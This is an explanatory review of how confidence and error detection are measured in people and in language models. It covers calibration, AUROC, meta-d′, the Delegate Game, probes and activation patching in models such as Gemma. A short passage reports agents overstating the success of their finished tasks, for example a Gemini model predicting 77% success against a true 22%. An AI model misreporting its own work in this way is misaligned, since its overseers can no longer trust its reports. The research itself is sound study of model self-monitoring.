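*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives precise models of how confidence might arise. Suppose dots move either left (d = −1) or right (d = +1), with equal probability. The brain receives evidence X, which equals d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise.

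In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same X that determined the choice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the choice is correct is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|)).

If X is 0.2, the person answers "right" with about 60% confidence, and if X is −0.2, they answer "left" with the same confidence. Confidence is lowest when X is zero, at 50%. It can't go lower, because any evidence that favoured the other direction would also have changed the answer. With more than two options, confidence can fall below 50%, but a first-order system that always picks the best-supported answer still can't rate a different answer as more likely.

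One way past this limit is for more evidence to arrive after the choice. Suppose the person answers "right" when X is 0.2 and then receives a second sample of −1.0. The two samples add up to −0.8, so confidence in "right" falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 17%, and the person now believes the answer was wrong. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model, a mathematical version of Rabbitt's late votes.

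A second-order model separates the evidence used for confidence from the evidence used for the choice. Fleming and Daw introduce it with an example involving two people. Suppose a friend who is correct 84% of the time says the dots moved right, while your own view of them gives X = −1.5. On your evidence alone, the odds that they moved right are about 0.05 to 1. Your friend's answer is 5.3 times as likely if the dots did move right (84% against 16%), so it raises the odds to about 0.26 to 1, a probability of 21%. This calculation assumes that your noise is independent of your friend's.

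Fleming and Daw propose that people judge themselves in much the same way. One internal signal produces the choice, and a partly separate signal, together with the choice itself, produces the confidence. How many errors a person detects depends on how accurate the second signal is and how strongly it correlates with the first. If both signals contain the same noise, the noise that caused a wrong choice will also distort the confidence, and Fleming and Daw's account reduces to a first-order one. To detect its error, a language model that multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 48 would need some signal that didn't depend on the 48.

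Some human evidence favours the second-order model. If people use their own answers as evidence, confidence ratings given after an answer should distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than ratings given before it. Fleming and Daw found this pattern in a published experiment in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Fleming also reports that damaging or temporarily disrupting parts of the prefrontal cortex can change how well people's confidence tracks their performance without changing the performance itself. This would be hard to explain if a single signal produced both the answer and the confidence in it.

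Another common finding is that as a task gets easier, people become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors. Researchers have treated this pattern as a signature of confidence in one's own decisions, but Fleming and Daw show that all three models produce it, so it is less useful for telling them apart. In the first-order model, errors on easy trials occur only when the noise barely pushes X past zero, which leaves weak evidence for the choice. A model can therefore be less confident in its errors without having a second signal.

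### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a person answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and rates each answer's confidence as high, middle or low.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Middle | 15 | 9 | 63% |
| Low | 5 | 12 | 29% |

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The 50 high-rated right answers are rated above the 21 wrong answers with middle or low ratings, and the 15 middle-rated right answers are rated above the 12 wrong answers with low ratings. The right answer therefore has the higher rating in 50 × 21 + 15 × 12 = 1,230 pairs. The two ratings are equal in 50 × 9 + 15 × 9 + 5 × 12 = 645 pairs, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is (1,230 + 322.5) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

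Now suppose the three ratings stand for 85%, 60% and 30%. These are close to the shares of right answers at each rating, so the person is well calibrated, with an average confidence of about 70%. If the person lowers every rating by 20 percentage points, the average falls to about 50%, although 70% of the answers are still right. Calibration is now poor, but the AUROC is still 0.74 because the answers are ranked in the same order as before.

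The identical 30% ratings for long multiplications, described earlier, were perfectly calibrated but gave no clue to which answers were wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a more useful hypothetical model, which reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. This model is overconfident on average, but its ratings identify every error. Sensitivity is therefore the property to measure when testing whether confidence drops when something goes wrong, though calibration matters when someone has to interpret a single rating.

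### What d′ and meta-d′ add

Someone who is better at the task will usually get a higher AUROC without being any better at self-monitoring. Psychologists have long known about this weakness. To separate the two abilities, they first measure how well a person does the task.

For a task with two possible answers, the usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a person answers "right" on 84% of the trials in which the dots move right and on 16% of those in which they move left. We convert each share into a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. The z-scores are about +1 and −1, and d′ is the difference between them, 2. In the dot model, d′ is the distance between the average evidence for the two directions, −1 and +1, in standard deviations of the noise.

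The dot model also shows why d′ is needed. An ideal first-order observer with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% of answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it gets 84% right and has an AUROC of about 0.80. Both observers use all their evidence when judging confidence, so the second has a higher AUROC only because its evidence is better.

Meta-d′ expresses confidence on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce the person's confidence ratings. If a person has a d′ of 2 but gives ratings like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5, their meta-d′ is 1.5 and the ratio meta-d′/d′, called metacognitive efficiency, is 0.75. This ratio corrects for how well the person does the task, so both ideal observers in the last paragraph score 1.

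The ratio can exceed 1 when confidence draws on information that the choice didn't use. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, such ratios appeared together with error detection. If the 100 answers in the table came from a two-choice task and the person didn't favour either response, an ideal first-order observer with the same accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.67, which is lower than the person's 0.74. With only 100 answers, the difference could be due to chance, but over thousands it would suggest that the ratings drew on a second source of evidence.

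*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the ratio to three language models. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Every ratio was above 0.5 but clearly below 1, so the models' ratings used only part of the available information. GPT-5 reasoned before answering, so its results don't measure silent computation, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ran with its reasoning mode off. The researchers also warn that the ratio may not be completely independent of performance, or of a general tendency to give high or low ratings.

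The ratio also requires a choice between two answers, but a question such as "What is 6 times 7, minus 5?" has countless possible answers. Cacioli used the ratio for open-ended trivia in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew it because the method forced the result close to 1. The replacement measure divides the information that confidence gives about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. For the table above, the result is about 0.16, so the ratings remove about 16% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right. Cacioli obtained values between 0.15 and 0.30 from the output probabilities of four small models with no separate reasoning stage.

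Cacioli also had to correct the program that marked the answers. It had marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, often because the answer was part of a longer sentence. Fixing this changed which models appeared best at judging their own answers. Every measure of this kind depends on accurate marking, because a model that is rightly confident will look overconfident if its correct answers are marked wrong.

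### The limits of human self-knowledge

People can often tell that they have made an error, but they are much less reliable at reporting what went on in their minds. The classic demonstration is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

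Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases give a plausible reason for their behaviour rather than observing its cause. Their main evidence was that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often guessed the same reasons as the people who had been in it. An explanation that an outsider could have produced isn't evidence of privileged access to the cause. Psychologists call these sincere but made-up explanations confabulation. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an explanation that looks similar from the outside. It described carrying the one, although the model had added by another method.

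Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and some fluently defended the choice by describing features that only the rejected face had. This failure to notice a mismatch between a choice and its result is now known as choice blindness.

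Confidence can also rest on indirect cues. Asher Koriat (1997) studied how people predict whether they will remember something they are learning. He argued that they cannot directly observe how strong a memory is, and infer it from cues such as how closely two words seem related. People gave too little weight to factors that improve memory, such as how many times they had studied the words.

Familiarity is another such cue, and it can mislead people about whether they remember the answer to an arithmetic problem. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) repeatedly gave people problems and asked them, before each one, to decide in under a second whether they could recall the answer or would have to calculate it. When a familiar pair of numbers returned with a different operation, people often judged that they could recall the answer, although they had never solved that problem.

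Confidence based on a cue such as familiarity can still be accurate, because people can often answer questions that feel familiar. It fails when the cue doesn't predict performance, as when someone gets a familiar question wrong, so a good test of error detection has to include such cases.

### What carries over to language models

AUROC needs only a set of answers, each with a rating and a mark for right or wrong, so it applies to models without change. The opt-out test also transfers easily, as does the comparison between tests a subject chose to take and tests it couldn't decline.

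Methods based on response time don't transfer to silent computation, because a model's activations pass through the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one of equal length. But a model can do more processing at the tokens after its answer, as it can at filler tokens, so something like Rabbitt's late votes is possible. Researchers have looked for second-order signals at those positions.

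Repeating a question is also less informative with a model than with a person. Brain activity varies between trials, so a person may judge the same dots correctly once and wrongly later, and the experimenter can compare their confidence on the two trials. A model given exactly the same prompt computes essentially the same activations every time. Its answers may differ, but only because the program running it picks tokens at random from the same probabilities. To compare a good silent computation with a bad one on the same problem, researchers have to change something, such as the wording, the filler or the activations.

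A language model's statements of doubt need more scrutiny than a monkey's bets because the model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people express doubt about difficult questions. It could reproduce that pattern convincingly without using any information about its own computation. The human studies of confabulation give another reason for caution, since people's explanations sounded just as reasonable when they were wrong.

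Psychologists can hurry people, hide the stimulus or swap a photograph, and in animals they can switch off a brain region, but they can't replace the 42 in someone's head with 48 and then ask whether the sum felt right. An advantage of studying models is that researchers who can edit a model's activations can try this and compare the result with sham trials. They can also change the signal that determines the answer while leaving other signals alone. If the model's confidence then falls even though it gives its new answer with a high output probability, the confidence can't have come from that probability alone.

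## Does a model's confidence track its own errors or only how hard a question looks?

Much of the research on this question goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. When models answered multiple-choice questions without written steps, the larger models' output probabilities were well calibrated if the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it assigned to "true", called P(True), was also informative about whether the answer was correct. The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer. These predictions were good overall but poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

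A prediction made before the model answers, like a feeling of knowing in people, comes too early to reflect an error in the answer. Confidence that the model states after answering might reflect one, but it could also depend only on the question and what the model has stored about the subject.

### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Cacioli measured the output probability of four small open models as they answered trivia questions without a separate reasoning stage. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest output probability would raise accuracy from 48% to 74% for one version of Llama 3 and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2. Kumaran's multiple-choice tests, described earlier, gave lower figures for output probability and even lower ones for stated confidence.

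Some newer models' stated confidence is better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-5.2, 0.79 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.74 for Qwen3-30B, the lowest of the six. The prompts didn't ask for a chain of thought, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can reason before they answer, so their results may not describe silent computation.

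The models used very little of the scale. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and only 79% of those were right.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured sensitivity with a form of meta-d'. They chose a cutoff near the top of the scale, converted the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated above it to z-scores, and took the difference. A larger difference means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better.

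| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for every model, although the models' accuracy hardly changed between the scales that start at zero. On the 60–100 scale, the models kept choosing numbers near 100 instead of spreading their ratings over the range. A low score for stated confidence may therefore partly reflect the rating scale, and may underestimate the information the model has.

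Dai and Wang also report metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d' to d', which ranged from 0.62 to 0.92 on the 0–100 scale. This ratio is harder to interpret because they calculated both meta-d' and d' from the confidence ratings. Cacioli withdrew an earlier set of ratios because of a similar problem. Comparing one model's meta-d' across scales avoids this problem because it doesn't use the ratio.

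### Why a shared estimate of difficulty can predict errors

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions and always have the same confidence as each other.

| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Confidence of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | right | right | high |
| 40 | wrong | wrong | low |
| 10 | right | wrong | high on 5, low on 5 |
| 10 | wrong | right | high on 5, low on 5 |

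Model A gets 50 questions right, with high confidence in 45, and 50 wrong, with high confidence in 5. Its confidence has an AUROC of 0.90, which would look strong in any of the studies above. But B's confidence predicts A's errors equally well, because it is identical to A's. On the 20 questions where only one model is right, the AUROC is 0.5, so neither model's confidence indicates which of them is wrong.

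Language models could easily make similar estimates of how hard a question is, because they learn which questions are hard from much of the same text. If a model bases its confidence on such an estimate and silently computes 6 times 7 as 48, its confidence stays high because the question still looks easy.

Moran and Whiting tested whether real models resemble A and B. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and separately had them attempt the questions. The models usually wrote some reasoning before answering "yes" or "no" about whether they could solve a question, so the results are only indirect evidence about silent computation.

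Some models answer "yes" much more readily than others, which makes their yes-or-no answers hard to compare. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but when asked which they can solve, one answers "yes" for the easiest 80 and the other for only the easiest 40. An ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, a measure from psychological testing. It assumes that each model has a continuous level of confidence and answers "yes" above some threshold, then estimates how strongly the two models' confidence levels are related. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

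Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scales that could explain the correlations among the models. On general-knowledge questions, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models seemed to rank the questions similarly and to differ mainly in where they set the threshold. Results on broader knowledge and law were similar but less clear-cut. On mathematics and programming, the answers didn't fit the method's assumptions, so they treat those results as exploratory.

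Even the shared ranking was only a rough guide to which questions the models would get right. On general knowledge, its correlation with the models' shared pattern of success was 0.59. This fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models were right, wrong, confident or unconfident.

In the most direct test, Moran and Whiting took pairs of models in which one said it could solve a question and the other said it couldn't, and checked whether the confident one did better. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no relationship. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Even these small values could arise without self-knowledge, because a strong model that usually says "yes" will tend to beat a weak model that usually says "no". When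 the researchers compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except one.

The exception was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the average was 0.072. The relationship there came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason in writing. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in writing first and then reported how it went. Doing this doesn't require any sense of how reliable their silent computation is.

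For several models, Moran and Whiting also compared two predictors of each model's errors: its own confidence and the average "yes" rate across all the models. The average was the better predictor in six of seven comparisons, and the seventh was nearly a tie. This is weaker evidence than the paired test because averaging over many models removes random variation, so the average could predict better even if each model's confidence partly tracked its own errors.

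*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by training models to predict which answers were correct. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's errors better than Llama3-70B predicted its own. A stronger model might do this just by knowing more of the answers, so the researchers also hid the answers from the predictors, and again found little sign of self-knowledge.

### The Delegate Game

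*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measures what models do when knowing their own uncertainty would improve their scores, rather than asking them how confident they are. The experiments follow the opt-out tests used with animals.

In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions as a baseline. In a new conversation, it sees 50 other questions and a record of how a fictional teammate did on them. It then receives the test questions one at a time and can either answer each one or pass it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right as possible for the team. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the best strategy is to pass the teammate any question the model has less than a 40% chance of getting right.

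The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA (obscure facts), each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. The multiple-choice answers were single letters, so most of the models, which ran without a reasoning mode, computed them silently.

A model could do well by passing on questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, a human rating of difficulty. For models whose output probabilities are available, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right and controlled for that estimate.

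The main result is the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer and whether it was right at baseline, meaning how closely the two are related after removing what the controls explain. It reached at most 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Many models had values reliably above zero on at least one set, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better.

Whether a model answers correctly is a crude measure of its uncertainty, because it can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With four options, entropy is 2 bits when each has a 25% probability and about 0.24 bits when one has 97% and the others 1% each. The partial correlation between baseline entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, which means entropy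 accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in delegation that the controls left unexplained. Most models whose probabilities were available showed reliable correlations on both multiple-choice sets.

As in the animal tests, a model might opt out only because no answer is strong enough to compete with the option to delegate. Ackerman tested this by having several of the successful models first state only whether they would answer. If they chose to answer, they saw the question again. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

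Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 used its uncertainty well enough for the team to do better than both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's models usually delegated too rarely. Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. For example, several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

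### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is shown a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It must give a different answer. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also told them that their answer had been lost and asked them to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in this neutral version and 60% when told it was wrong, the rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points, for a score of 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

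A model could also change its answers by guessing, by picking implausible options or by becoming more random. Ackerman checked whether the new answers were better than guesses, whether they tended to be the model's second choice at baseline, and whether entropy stayed the same or fell. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its reasoning mode off, passed only on the science questions.

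This is evidence that some models have information about an answer before they give it, but not that they notice errors, since the researcher tells them the answer was wrong.

### Do the two results conflict?

Moran and Whiting find no sign of self-knowledge specific to a model, while Ackerman finds a weak but real link between a model's uncertainty and its decisions. Both findings can be true if all models are uncertain about the same questions, because each model's decisions can then follow its own uncertainty without distinguishing it from the others.

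Ackerman's controls don't rule this out. They describe the question or estimate how well people would do on it, but some questions may be hard for language models in ways these controls miss. Removing that shared difficulty requires a comparison with other models. The abstention test on Gemma 3 27B, described earlier, included a comparison with GPT-4o. One other model captures shared difficulty only partially, but the result suggests that Gemma's decisions used some information specific to Gemma.

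The methods also differ in what they can detect. Moran and Whiting collected a single "yes" or "no" per question, which hides any difference between slight and strong confidence. Ackerman also asked models to rate their confidence in words or numbers. Compared with the models' decisions in the game, these ratings usually followed surface difficulty more closely and baseline entropy less closely. A model could therefore have a weak signal about itself that affects its choices but is mostly missing from the confidence it reports.

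In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal by training probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes used either that model's own activations or another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. When models agree this often, a probe on one can predict another's errors without any information specific to that other model, as with models A and B.

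The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success slightly better than any other model's did. In an analysis that included a larger model among the alternatives, the advantage, averaged over layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC for the three main models. It was absent in the early layers and grew towards the later ones, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact.

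There was no advantage on mathematics. This result matters more for silent computation, because a multi-step calculation can fail even when the model knows every fact it needs. But the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer, so they could not have picked up a mistake the model made later.

These studies suggest that most of the useful information in a model's confidence is shared with other models, and that a small part is specific to its own knowledge of facts. Ackerman found no difference between factual and reasoning questions, so the games don't support as sharp a division between the two as the probes do. Limiting the Delegate Game to questions on which models disagree would show more directly whether they act on knowledge of themselves.

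### Using confidence to decide when to reason in writing

Confidence can be useful even if it mostly reflects shared difficulty. For example, a model could first answer silently and write out its reasoning only if its confidence is low. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this on three open models and seven sets of questions in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025).

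In one question, a host invites two families of six and three families of four to a party, but eight people are ill and a quarter as many have other commitments. Asked how many people come, one model silently answered 25, though only 24 were invited. With written reasoning, it reached the right answer, 14. A good confidence signal would trigger written reasoning for this question, but not when the model silently answers that a swan won't fit in a shoebox.

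The researchers compared four signals. Two came from the output probabilities of the silent answer: perplexity, which reflects how improbable its tokens were on average, and margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely predictions. The others were P(True) and the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. For each signal, they used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that saved the most text while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of that of always reasoning in writing, then applied it to the rest. For each model, the table gives the results for the signal that most reduced the use of written reasoning.

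| Model | Accuracy, always silent | Accuracy, always in writing | Accuracy with the best signal | Questions sent for written reasoning | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% (margin) | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% (P(True)) | 74% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 79.1% | 78.4% (P(True)) | 91% | 7% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, skipped written reasoning on about a third of the questions and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Skipping the same number at random would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Qwen3-32B lost 1 point, compared with about 4 for random skipping. The reduction in text was smaller than the share of questions skipped, presumably because the models would have reasoned only briefly about the questions they were confident on.

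No signal worked well for every model. The margin worked best for GPT-OSS-20B but did not reduce the use of written reasoning on either Qwen model. Stated confidence was nearly useless, since its thresholds sent at least 99% of questions to written reasoning in all three models. A perfect signal would have sent only 32 to 46% of questions to written reasoning. It would also have raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, because written reasoning sometimes turns a correct silent answer into a wrong one.

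The savings also depended on the task. On some sets of commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the two larger models could match the accuracy of always reasoning in writing with 30 to 50% fewer tokens. They saved little on school mathematics, where most silent answers were wrong and even a perfect signal could have accepted only a few. Some of the success may therefore come from recognising the type of question. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test whether another model's confidence would have worked equally well, so their results show that silent confidence is useful but not that the model is monitoring itself.

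### Predicting success at a task

A model could also use its confidence to decide whether to attempt a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They switched off written reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction, and had it write the program in a separate run.

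Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would complete better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although successive Claude models did improve.

In a second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that each model could do about half of them. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and accepted about half the offers, which raised its profits. But the AUROC of its predictions didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

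The last experiment used 500 longer software tasks, which models worked through in many steps, running code and reading the results. After each step, they estimated their chance of eventual success. The models mostly wrote out their work, so the experiment provides little evidence about silent computation, but being able to review everything they had done should have made self-assessment easier. Only four of the ten models separated success from failure significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

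Other researchers found the same overconfidence when models judged their finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewed its completed tasks and predicted a 77% success rate, but the true rate was 22%. Models tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in their work, though they were still overconfident.

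## Do models evaluate an answer separately from producing it?

A model's stated confidence may reflect how probable the answer was when the model generated it, or a separate evaluation of the finished answer. The difference matters for noticing errors, because a signal that led to a wrong answer is likely to favour that answer again when the model judges it. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this in three papers published in 2026. Their main experiments use short questions that models answer silently, and they score only the answers, not the hidden steps that led to them.

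### How a model produces a confidence rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions along with its earlier answers. Each answer was followed by a line break, then an instruction to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token gave the rating.

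The model might work out its confidence only at that final colon, after the request for a rating, or it might evaluate the answer at the line break and retrieve the result later. Each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can contain information about the question and answer but not about the request.

To tell these apart, the researchers used activation patching, which damages a computation and then restores one piece of it.

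1. They ran the prompt normally and saved the activations. A rating of "Highly likely" counts as 85% confidence.
2. They ran it again after replacing the answer's tokens with an average taken from other trials. The model no longer had the answer to evaluate, and its rating fell to the lowest class, which counts as 5%.
3. They repeated the damaged run but put back the saved activations at one token in one layer.
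4. They measured how much of the lost confidence returned. A rise from 5% to 25%, for example, would restore a quarter of the lost 80 points.

Across 200 high-confidence trials, restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 of 62 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activation at the next token recovered none. Restoring the activation at the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after about layer 30. Information about the model's confidence therefore seems to be present at the line break in earlier layers than at the colon.

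The restored line break must carry information about confidence itself, not just a copy of the answer for later layers to evaluate. When the researchers inserted line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between trials with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts.

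Another experiment used a shorter prompt and blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking direct attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. This suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

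The researchers consider this the main route but not the only one. Restoring about a quarter of the lost confidence shows that the line break contributes, but other routes could account for much of the rest. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the instructions in between.

The stored signal also contains information beyond output probability. Six summaries of the answer's output probability explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where the model selects its first token, had no effect on stated confidence. However, stated confidence was no better than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

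The main findings held in Qwen 2.5 7B and, less clearly, in Magistral Small, a Mistral model that writes out its reasoning first. In Magistral, replacing the line-break activations with an average didn't affect the rating, presumably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A signal could affect the confidence a model reports without affecting anything else it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, discussed earlier, tests whether confidence also causes a model to withhold an answer. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, giving a single number for each, first without the option to abstain and then with it.

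The causal test used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations. The researchers chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which its preference was weak. Gemma answered all 50 correctly. The pattern was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. At the strongest setting, adding the pattern on new questions reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

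The pattern clearly affects abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the questions by how strongly Gemma tended to answer rather than abstain, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma abstains whenever that option is its most probable reply, so this shift is almost the same as abstaining less.

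Abstaining more also improved accuracy only a little. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steering made it answer only a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. We would expect a larger difference if the steered signal predicted Gemma's errors well.

The researchers also told models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers used the most effective of 20 rewordings.

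Models' decisions to abstain reflect something that output probability doesn't capture, which is evidence that they evaluate an answer separately from producing it. In a new prompt, each model saw its answer and rated its confidence in it. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for output probability. Yet the ratings and output probability together predicted abstention better than either did alone, in all four models and with controls for difficulty.

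That something doesn't appear to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right. The researchers trained a probe to predict correctness from Gemma's activations just before it answered. What the probe added to the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance (AUROC 0.51). The researchers describe their results as consistent with second-order confidence but not proof of it. Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness is also consistent with these results.

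### Checking an answer and trying again

To find out whether the line-break signal also helps a model notice mistakes, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 7,227 trivia questions in three stages.

1. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence.
2. A new prompt showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It replied with only "Y" or "N".
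3. Another prompt showed it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer to be.

Gemma always chose its most probable next token, so it couldn't improve an answer through random sampling alone. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. The first two stages were silent, but the second attempts often contained written reasoning, which may account for some of the improvement.

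Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also confirmed 68% of its wrong ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, tested on 3,500 questions, rejected about half of its wrong answers, but it also rejected slightly more of its right answers than Gemma did.

| Result | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first → second attempt | 75.5% → 79.2% | 58.5% → 63.2% |
| Right answers confirmed | 98% | 95% |
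| Wrong answers confirmed | 68% | 50% |
| Predicting which errors it catches: output probability | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Predicting which errors it catches: stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Predicting which errors it catches: line-break probe | 0.958 | 0.917 |
| Predicting which changed errors it fixes: line-break probe | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The last five rows of the table cover only wrong answers. The last four are AUROCs, which measure how well a signal separates the errors the model rejected from those it confirmed. In Gemma, output probability was useless for this. Stated confidence, which Gemma gave before it knew there would be a check, was informative, and a probe on the line-break activations did much better.

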